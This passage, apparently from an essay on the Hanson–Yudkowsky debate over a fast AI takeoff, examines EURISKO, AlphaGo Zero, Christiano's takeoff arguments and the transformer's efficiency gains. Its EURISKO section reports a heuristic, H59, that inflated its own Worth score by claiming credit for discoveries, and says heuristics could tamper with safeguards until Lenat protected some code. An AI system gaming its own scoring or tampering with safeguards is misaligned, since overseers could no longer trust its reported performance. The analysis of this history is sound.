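Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth starts at a human pace, speeds up as machines take over the work and the generations get shorter, and settles into a faster exponential once the generations cannot get any shorter. It then levels off near some upper limit, which might be far below the best possible mind. For example, suppose the first generation takes six months, each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and each raises capability by 20 per cent. After 31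 generations, or about 4.8 years, the generation time is down to a week and the system is about 285 times as capable. With no lower limit on the generation time, the singularity would follow about ten weeks later. If the minimum is a week, capability takes about a year and a half to double twenty more times.

The case for a foom therefore depends on how short a generation can get and how much each one adds, as well as on *k* or *p*. Ord proposes that the leading AI laboratories report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few months of rapid progress. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year without a singularity. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity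 unless we already know the form of the equation.

The choice of scale can also mislead us. A steady gain on a logarithmic scale is exponential on an ordinary one, so two people can look at the same AI and disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Switching to a logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, but other changes of scale can. If a system makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity while its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. The system would then be perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but not infinitely intelligent.

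### Where neutrons and ideas differ

Fermi could predict what the pile would do because he understood how it worked. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that Yudkowsky had used that prediction for drama without making a comparable one, and that only Hanson had a model that gave numbers. Another reader answered that Hanson's numbers came from a loose comparison of a few historical events, whereas Fermi had described a mechanism and tested it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a tested model of the mechanism, as Fermi did. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that nobody can model AI nearly as well as Fermi modelled the pile, and treats this as a reason for more caution.

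A reader of *Recursion Magic*, another post in the debate, pointed out that people in an economy also differ from neutrons because they can choose what to do next. Office workers use their computer tools mostly for work other than improving those tools. If they had to spend all their time making better ones, a 10 per cent gain in productivity might be enough to keep the loop going. An AI project would have to decide how much of its computing power to use for improving its AI and how much for earning money, so *k* would depend partly on that decision.

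A neutron that leaves the pile is lost, which lowers *k*, whereas an inventor can still use an idea that leaks to a rival. Leakage in Hanson's sense can therefore speed up the feedback in every other project without weakening it in the project where the idea began. A single pile has no competitors, so we can learn about speed from the reactor, but not about whether one party would keep the gain.

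Yudkowsky himself raised the biggest difference between a reactor and a self-improving AI. One split atom is much like the next, but a programmer cannot keep making the same improvement to the same line of code, so each improvement has to be new. He therefore did not expect an AI to follow a smooth, calculable curve, and proposed only that one might look at its overall progress and ask what its average *k* was.

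*k* may fall as the easy ideas run out, which an average doesn't show. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and drops by 5 per cent each round. In the fifth round it falls below 1, and each initial improvement leads to a total of only about 14. Real reactors have a similar problem, because fission produces substances such as xenon that absorb neutrons. Operators can compensate by pulling out a control rod, but an AI that has run out of easy improvements has no equivalent way to raise *k*.

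How soon the easy ideas run out depends on how much room there is to improve. A contributor to *Why AI May Not Foom* noted that a program already 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. To double it twenty times, a program would have to start at about a millionth of the best possible efficiency. Nobody knows how far current AI is from that limit, and a system could also improve by learning to solve problems it could not solve before.

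Some discoveries raise *k* instead of lowering it. Yudkowsky used "insight" for a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. But he noted that insights do not recur, since nobody can repeat Newton's steps and get a calculus twice as powerful. AI's *k* might therefore jump with each insight and fall in between. A loop that gets no further insights from outside can die out, as happened with EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules.

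## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO, a program that would improve itself, as the foom scenario requires, but on a small scale. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to look for new ideas, and it could apply those heuristics to one another. More than twenty years after Lenat had moved on to other work, Yudkowsky wrote in *Recursion Magic* that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

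EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with elementary ideas about finite sets and 243 heuristics for finding interesting variations on them, and from these it reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that this seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM could invent mathematical concepts but not the new heuristics it needed to explore them. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for the program to study.

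### Rules as things to edit

Lenat gives the fullest account of the program in *EURISKO* (1983). He gave every concept, from a prime number to an energy gun in a war game, its own record. The journalist George Johnson compares each record to a box with labelled slots for different kinds of information. One slot held a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000. The energy gun's Worth began at 500 and fell to 100 because many simulated battles showed that ships with enough armour were immune to it.

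Each broad topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. EURISKO took the top task, ran the heuristics that looked relevant, and recorded what they produced and how long they took. If the task failed, it usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same kind of record as everything else, so a task could also be to improve a heuristic.

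Lenat describes what happened to one heuristic, H12. It had been useful many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to its agenda. H12 had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, which required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO replaced the AND between the conditions with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before and saved no time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It treated most of these as probably too sweeping, so it followed each only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of one other.

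This is literally recursive self-improvement, since EURISKO became better at editing its own rules. But the gain was very small, because it had learned to avoid only one kind of bad edit.

Another heuristic, H59, soon had a Worth close to the maximum of 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see why it scored so well. He eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they could have tampered with any safeguard he wrote in the same way. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not change.

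Yudkowsky called EURISKO's feedback loop more closed than any that had existed before. The loop was unusual, but Lenat's paper shows two important gaps in it. EURISKO could rewrite its rules, including its rules about rules, but Lenat had to add a protected level of code to stop heuristics from awarding themselves credit, because the program worked worse without it. He also made the main control loop, which ran the rules, editable, but every change EURISKO made to it caused a bug.

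### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a competition based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about fifty adjustable features, and a fleet could contain up to a hundred different ships, so nobody could check all the possibilities. The designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that about twenty huge ships were best.

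Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and started the program with a fleet much like the designers' favourite. EURISKO changed the fleet, fought simulated battles between versions, and looked for rules that would explain why one had won. At first the changes were random. Then it found that more armour helped, as did more and smaller ships. It also produced a general rule that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it.

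EURISKO entered the 1981 tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire cut an opponent from 20 ships to 15 and EURISKO from 96 to 81. Three exchanges later, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won all six rounds, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, in which most ships were fast and had no armour.

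Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox add in a LessWrong wiki article that the organisers changed the rules only a week before the second tournament, and later threatened to cancel the event if Lenat entered again. Lenat mentions neither in his paper, but he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest when he wrote it, so the threat may have come afterwards.

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the problem, and about every twelve hours he went through its work, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked.

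He also said that most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This was a clever way to win the game but no use to a real navy. The program's lead over people was also smaller than the story suggests, since the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet.

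### What else it found, and who has checked

In elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. It judged 200 of them interesting, and the people who inspected them agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that EURISKO found no powerful ones specific to sets or numbers. EURISKO did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where one early discovery was a compact device that performed two logical operations at once.

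Lenat also used EURISKO to simulate animals that competed and reproduced. The animals barely evolved when mutations were random, but evolved quickly once heuristics guided the mutations. An animal might get thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation, because the program had learned which changes worked well together. Changing the search process itself made evolution much more efficient, though Lenat gave no figures.

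Few people have been able to check these results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had seriously tried to confirm them. That overlooked Haase, who had built a new version called Cyrano at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Cyrano started from operations on sets and arrived at the concept of number. This showed that others could make the general approach work, but it didn't confirm that Lenat's program had done everything he reported.

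Lenat had kept EURISKO's code private and later said that he had no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer found it in a public archive of old Stanford files, along with AM and files related to Traveller. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". Repeating the tournament result would be much harder than running the program, because the code contains no record of the choices Lenat made each morning, and by his own estimate they mattered more than the program did.

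### Why it stopped improving

Lenat's first explanation was about how the programs represented ideas. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp code. To generalise "a set whose members are all sets", for example, it could replace "set" with "list" and get a list whose members are all lists. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to the code often produced sensible new concepts. But as AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to them rarely made sense.

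The problem was worse for heuristics, some of which had conditions or actions more than a page long. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown say that learning new heuristics proved much harder than Lenat had expected, and stress how much depends on the representation. In EURISKO, Lenat had divided each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. But the slots would eventually fill up too, so the program had to keep inventing new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

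In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic about this. According to *Lenat's creativity* (1993), he later concluded that both programs had ultimately failed at creative discovery and that a program needs far more knowledge to keep going. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary, traces this view to EURISKO's dependence on human judgment, which convinced him that machines need common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down by hand the ordinary facts that people take for granted.

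Yudkowsky's explanation was that each of EURISKO's improvements led to too few further ones, so its *k* was below 1. This didn't surprise him, because the program began far below human intelligence and changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures. It also had no insights, in his sense, to speed up its search.

We can estimate *k* very roughly from the work on mathematics. Lenat supplied 50 heuristics for that subject, and EURISKO found 11 valuable new ones. If we count this as one round, *k* was about 0.22, and the 11 would lead to only about three more. A longer run might have produced a higher figure, and one excellent heuristic could be worth more than ten ordinary ones. Still, EURISKO would have had to be several times as productive to reach the threshold.

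Yudkowsky's account is compatible with Lenat's two, because a low *k* describes the failure without explaining it. Either unsuitable representations or a lack of knowledge would lower *k*. We need to know which mattered more to predict whether a later program would do better, but nobody ran the experiments needed to find out. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for this reason. Lenat admitted that it was circular to explain his programs' successes by criteria he had drawn from those successes.

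The cause is much clearer in Yudkowsky's second example, the optimising compiler. An ordinary compiler gains nothing from a second pass over its own code, but one that runs out of time before trying every possible optimisation could try more of them if it were faster. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and each version's gain over the original is proportional to the speed of the compiler that produced it, the second version is 24 per cent faster than the original and the third is 24.8 per cent faster. The total gain never exceeds 25 per cent, since *k* is 0.2 and 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25. The speed would grow without limit only if the first pass at least doubled it.

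Even this is generous, because it assumes that the easy optimisations never run out. A reader said that Microsoft's compilers, which use data from a program's runs to decide how to speed it up, achieve worthwhile but modest gains. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky said that a process fed back into itself can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. A compiler's output is bounded because it must not change what the program does. EURISKO also stalled, even though it could change what its rules did and so had no such obvious limit.

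### Architecture or content

Hanson drew a broader lesson from EURISKO. In "I Heart Cyc", a post collected in his book with Yudkowsky, he defended Lenat's view that researchers overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. The architecture of a mind or program is the general structure by which it learns and searches, and its content is the many particular facts, skills and tools it holds.

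This view supports his doubt that an AI able to edit itself would know what to edit. If he is right, better learning methods would not quickly make up for the huge store of knowledge that a weak AI lacks, and a small project would have to build that store or get it from others.

Yudkowsky thought that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. The discussion under *Recursion Magic* points to several of his earlier essays on the subject, including *Artificial Addition*. In that parable, people who don't understand arithmetic try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as seven plus six equals thirteen. They conclude that a good calculator must need an enormous number of facts, but it needs a method of adding, which would supply them all. Yudkowsky similarly expects a good enough architecture to acquire its content quickly. But we don't know whether common sense follows a single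 short rule, as addition does.

EURISKO's record supports Hanson's side of this argument in one respect. Its most general methods, such as making random variations and keeping the best, rarely produced anything useful and ended up with low Worth. Lenat found it usually more efficient to write a specific heuristic for a new situation. He also had to enter a lot of knowledge by hand for every new subject.

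But the change from two large slots to dozens of small ones was a change in structure, and it turned worthless edits into useful ones. The tournament results also fit poorly with the idea that a lack of common sense held EURISKO back. Lenat credited part of its success to that lack, because human players copied real navies while the program had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. He concluded that automated discovery works best in subjects people have barely explored, where they have little knowledge to give a program anyway.

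Cyc in effect tested Lenat's remedy. He had predicted that once it held enough common sense, it would learn by reading and by doing its own experiments, according to an extract from an essay by Yuxi Liu in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million rules, and finds no evidence that the system became generally intelligent. This is strong evidence against writing knowledge down by hand, but weaker evidence against Hanson's belief that a capable mind needs a great deal of knowledge. Cyc may have had too little knowledge, or the wrong kind, or an architecture that could not use what it had.

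One reader of *Recursion Magic* pointed out that even if Lenat was right, a million sped-up copies of him could enter the missing facts very quickly. That would remove Hanson's obstacle for a project that already had human-level AI, but not for a cheap program weaker than one person. Such a program would have to acquire its knowledge without someone like Lenat checking its work every morning. AlphaGo Zero later did this in Go, a much narrower domain.

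## AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was stronger than a program that had beaten one of the world's best players. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, announced it in October 2017. Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that AI researchers had long wanted to reach superhuman performance with no human input. Unlike EURISKO, AlphaGo Zero trained without anyone correcting it.

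### What DeepMind removed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that each of these versions had two neural networks. A policy network suggested moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through practice. To choose a move, the program explored a tree of possible continuations. It judged the positions it reached partly with the value network and partly by playing quick games from those positions to the end.

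AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained without human games. A single network suggested moves and estimated who would win, using only the stones on the board in the current and recent positions. The tree search was also simpler because it no longer played quick games to the end.

DeepMind also had an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It had the new network design and training method, but its training began with human games, and it used board features that people had chosen.

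### One training cycle

The central idea was to use the tree search as the network's teacher. A cycle went like this:

1. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation worked its way down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the move's average result so far, and *U* = *CP*√*N*<sub>all</sub>/(1 + *N*). *P* is the probability the network first gave the move, *N* is how often the search has tried it, *N*<sub>all</sub> is the number of tries for all the moves in that position, and *C* is a constant. The search therefore began with moves the network liked and shifted towards those that turned out well.
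2. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated the winner and suggested next moves. The search then updated the average for every move on the path.
3. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chose each move with a probability proportional to how often the search had tried it. After that it took the most-tried move. It also added some random noise, so that it sometimes explored moves the network disliked.
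4. For each position, the program stored the search's probabilities, *π*, and the eventual winner, *z* (1 for a win and −1 for a loss).
5. Training adjusted the network's weights, *θ*, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ*π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, *v*. The second penalises move probabilities, *p*, that differ from the search's. The third discourages large weights.
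6. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck only about 2 per cent of the time.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search uses half its simulations on that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 50 per cent. The next search starts from this better estimate, so it can examine promising moves more deeply and produce new results for the network to learn from.

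This is a strong feedback loop with a very short generation time. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or 196 batches of 25,000, at about 22 minutes a batch. But it needed a lot of hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, playing the games one at a time would have taken more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have been running about 1,500 at once.

The loop also had a protected level, because training changed the network's weights but not its design, the search procedure or the training rule, all of which people had chosen. An automatic method did tune some search settings, and DeepMind tuned them again for a longer run using the network from the shorter one. But AlphaGo Zero itself never worked on how to build a better learner, so its improvement at Go was not recursive self-improvement in the sense the foom scenario needs.

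### Where the gains came from

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the exact version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues rated all the programs on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead should win about 75 per cent of games.

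| Program | Source of its training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play with the new method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| The same network without tree search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

The team trained four networks on the same self-play games to measure the effect of the network's design. Replacing the older layout with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting the winner. The team thought merging helped mainly because training on both tasks led the network to represent the board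 in a way that suited both.

Two changes in structure therefore made an enormous difference. But the residual design came from published research on image recognition, so it wasn't a DeepMind secret.

It is harder to tell how much giving up human games helped. In one test, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. But AlphaGo Master, which still used human games, had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 rating points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. The ratings don't separate the effects of larger networks or longer training, but they suggest that better design and training mattered more than discarding human knowledge.

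### Did it settle anything between Hanson and Yudkowsky?

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published two days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies were supposed to prevent any one AI from improving very quickly. But AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. He recalled saying that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result had proved him right.

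AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer new variations. Human knowledge of Go was good, but a suitable architecture could replace it in days. This is strong evidence against the idea that a lack of content would hold an AI back for long.

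How widely this lesson applies depends on why AlphaGo Zero learned so fast. Silver and colleagues say that people built up their knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games, so its main advantage may have been that it played them faster. It could play so fast because DeepMind had given it the complete rules, which let it work out the exact result of any move. A system learning chemistry or running a business can't get its results in 0.4 seconds.

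Yudkowsky expected this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. But he said that anyone relying on AI to learn the real world slowly should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, since the world would end if it were false.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools could be powerful. Programmers have long had superhuman ways to sort lists and to make predictions from data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more tool. He thought most useful software combines so many tools that managing the complexity becomes the main problem, and that architecture then matters much less than detail. He expected the same of a system able to do most of the work in an economy, and said it was arguably true of the human brain.

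Hanson had made a related point about earlier Go programs. A single product can improve in a few large steps, which he called lumpiness, and a small team can make those steps in secret. Nations grow much more steadily because their growth combines the work of many teams. Hanson thought a general AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's. He asked those who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI are both unusually general and unusually lumpy.

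One reader complained that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence. Earlier game programs had relied on complicated combinations of specialised parts, and AlphaGo Zero did better with fewer. The criticism is fair, because Hanson expected capable software to be complex. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said that a long run of AI systems growing more capable without growing more complex would change their mind, but that one example was weak evidence. Hanson accepted that if a few simple tools were enough for general intelligence, the team that found the last one might foom. He doubted the premise but didn't claim it was easy to disprove.

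The result is also mixed evidence on whether one project can stay ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that a single laboratory had pulled ahead of everyone else, and suggested that its TPUs or its expertise in using existing ideas might explain why. But DeepMind published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* in *Nature*, so its rivals could read how the program worked, whereas a laboratory that wanted to dominate the world would presumably keep its methods secret.

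### Would a weaker version come first?

Yudkowsky was most struck by how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from being unable to challenge professionals to being far too strong for them to beat. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its rate of progress.

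*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the main argument against expecting such a jump in general AI. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the economy and military power, so the world would change dramatically before any system could dominate it.

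*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a debate between the two men in late 2021, gives a testable version of Christiano's forecast. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extremely fast, since the essay puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

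Yudkowsky answered that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't look smooth in the ways that mattered at the time. The essay illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal might publish a paper about it when it goes from 5 to 15, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society. Similarly, Yudkowsky said, AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

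The two men tried to estimate the size of that break. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. He wanted to reduce that lead to account for better hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate differences between strong programs. He first suggested a lead of about five years, then seven to nine, and finally about ten. But he thought that programs had beaten the best human only slightly early.

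Christiano had begun by expressing progress in "stones", a traditional measure of the difference in strength between Go players. Yudkowsky was suspicious because someone could have searched the past for a scale that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This answers the charge of hindsight, but his own figures still show a large jump. A forecast about world output is less open to that charge because Christiano chose the measure in advance. But Yudkowsky doubted that world output would give much warning, because regulations could keep a useful AI out of the economy until a much stronger one no longer needed permission.

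Christiano also attributed the jump in Go to how few people had been investing in better Go programs. He argued that large jumps become rarer as a technology becomes more important and more people work on it. He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible precedent, and even they took years of work and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. This argument counts against a foom from a cheap project in a crowded field, but less against one that starts from an idea everyone else has neglected. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sudden advance.

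Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a precise disagreement over how long an AI would take to foom without human help. Both accepted that an AI that could foom in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower AI would arrive about 13 years earlier and have plenty of time to change the world first. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold, and doubted that the slower AI would clearly come even two years before the faster one.

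## The transformer

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a new architecture for translating sentences. Most leading AI systems now use it, and it is the clearest recent change in their architecture. People designed it, so it isn't evidence about whether an AI could improve itself. But it can help us judge how much one change in design may improve AI, and whether the inventor keeps the advantage.

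### What attention replaced

Until then, the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, often of a type called an LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It calculates each summary from the previous one and the next word, so it cannot start on the fiftieth word before finishing the forty-ninth. The chips that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of calculations in parallel, and processing words in sequence leaves much of that capacity unused. Developers could process several sentences at once, but memory limited how many. Information from the first word also had to be preserved through 49 updates to reach the fiftieth.

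Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain. In their network, every word can draw directly on every other word through a procedure called attention:

1. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the word needs from the rest of the sentence, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
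2. The network compares the word's query with the key of every word, which gives each pair a score. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the lists, because very large scores would make training difficult.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.
4. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using these weights.

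For a whole sentence, attention is softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*<sub>k</sub>)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the length of each query and key. The original network ran eight attention "heads" in parallel in each layer so that it could track different relationships at once. In one of the team's examples, several heads link the verb "making" to the words "more difficult" later in the sentence. Attention ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to mark each word's position.

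During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the network can process every word at the same time. The number of calculations that must run one after another stays the same however long the sentence is. But the network compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work. For ordinary sentences, this still takes little computation. With 50 words and 512 numbers representing each word, an attention layer needs roughly a tenth as many calculations as a recurrent one. Larger training runs became practical because a laboratory could use many more chips on the same text.

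Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, had already added attention to recurrent networks and gained 5.0 points on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human ones. The Google team kept the attention, dropped the recurrence, and used the same kind of shortcuts between layers that helped AlphaGo Zero. The transformer changed the structure of the network but still learned through an existing training method.

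### What the change was worth

In 2017 the improvement looked useful but not astonishing. The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, about two points more than the best earlier system, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. A smaller version, trained in 12 hours, also beat every earlier system on German, with less than a twentieth of the computing used by the best of them. On English-to-French, the larger model scored 41.8, only half a point more than the best earlier combination of networks, but with about a fiftieth of the computing. The smaller version did worse on French than several older systems.

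Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had cut the computing language models needed for a given performance about 20,000-fold in nine years. Using data from published models, they credited the transformer with a factor of 7. Successive gains multiply, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 7 is about 20 per cent of the total, or nearly two years of progress.

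Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer parts cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, cut it by a factor of only 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was below a factor of 100.

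They found most of the missing progress when they varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million adjustable numbers and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Text is never fully predictable, so no model could get its loss below about 1.9. The avoidable loss above that level fell in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for transformers and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs, where *C* is the amount of computing. At these rates, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

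| Scale of training | Transformer's gain in efficiency over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small experiment (avoidable loss of 3.4) | 7.9-fold |
| Larger experiment (avoidable loss of 2.5) | 29-fold |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | about 77-fold |
| Computing budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 352-fold |

The last figure is for an early transformer without later refinements. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, of which the switch to transformers made up 72 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by learning how to divide a computing budget between larger networks and more text. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6.

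The 2023 figures are uncertain because they extrapolate the trends to about 100,000 times as much computing as the experiments used. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another method of calculation gives an even wider range. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them as they spent on transformers. The conclusion that a couple of changes account for most of the measured progress is more secure, because it held in all these variations.

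The transformer's gain grows with scale, which makes a foom that starts from a cheap AI less likely. If a system with little computing power had invented the transformer, it would have become about eight times as efficient. The much larger gains went to laboratories that could afford enormous training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a change of this kind can look unremarkable in a small test, so a project without much hardware might overlook it. Other discoveries could help small systems just as much, but the team found few among the improvements they tested.

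### Large steps and small ones

Hanson doubts a local foom mainly because it would require unusually lumpy progress, with one team finding a step so large that it left everyone else behind. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he wrote that innovation is rarely that lumpy. In his interview with AI Impacts the same year, he gave the example of locomotives. The world's best locomotive hasn't improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. He added that a big insight needs small ones, as he had stressed in discussing Engelbart, and that these spread out its effect.

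Hanson compared AI with other fields by looking at how often researchers cite one another's papers. If AI depended on a few huge discoveries, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. But most fields follow nearly the same curve once we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In 2018 he offered this as a test that could change his mind, and predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other research.

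Hanson himself noticed a weakness in the test. Researchers might cite the year's most important paper about equally often whether it was slightly or vastly more important than the next, so citations would show a paper's rank but not the size of the step it described. The experiments on transformers and LSTMs measure that size more directly, and suggest that progress in language models was very lumpy. One change accounts for most of the gain, and most of the others improved efficiency by less than 50%.

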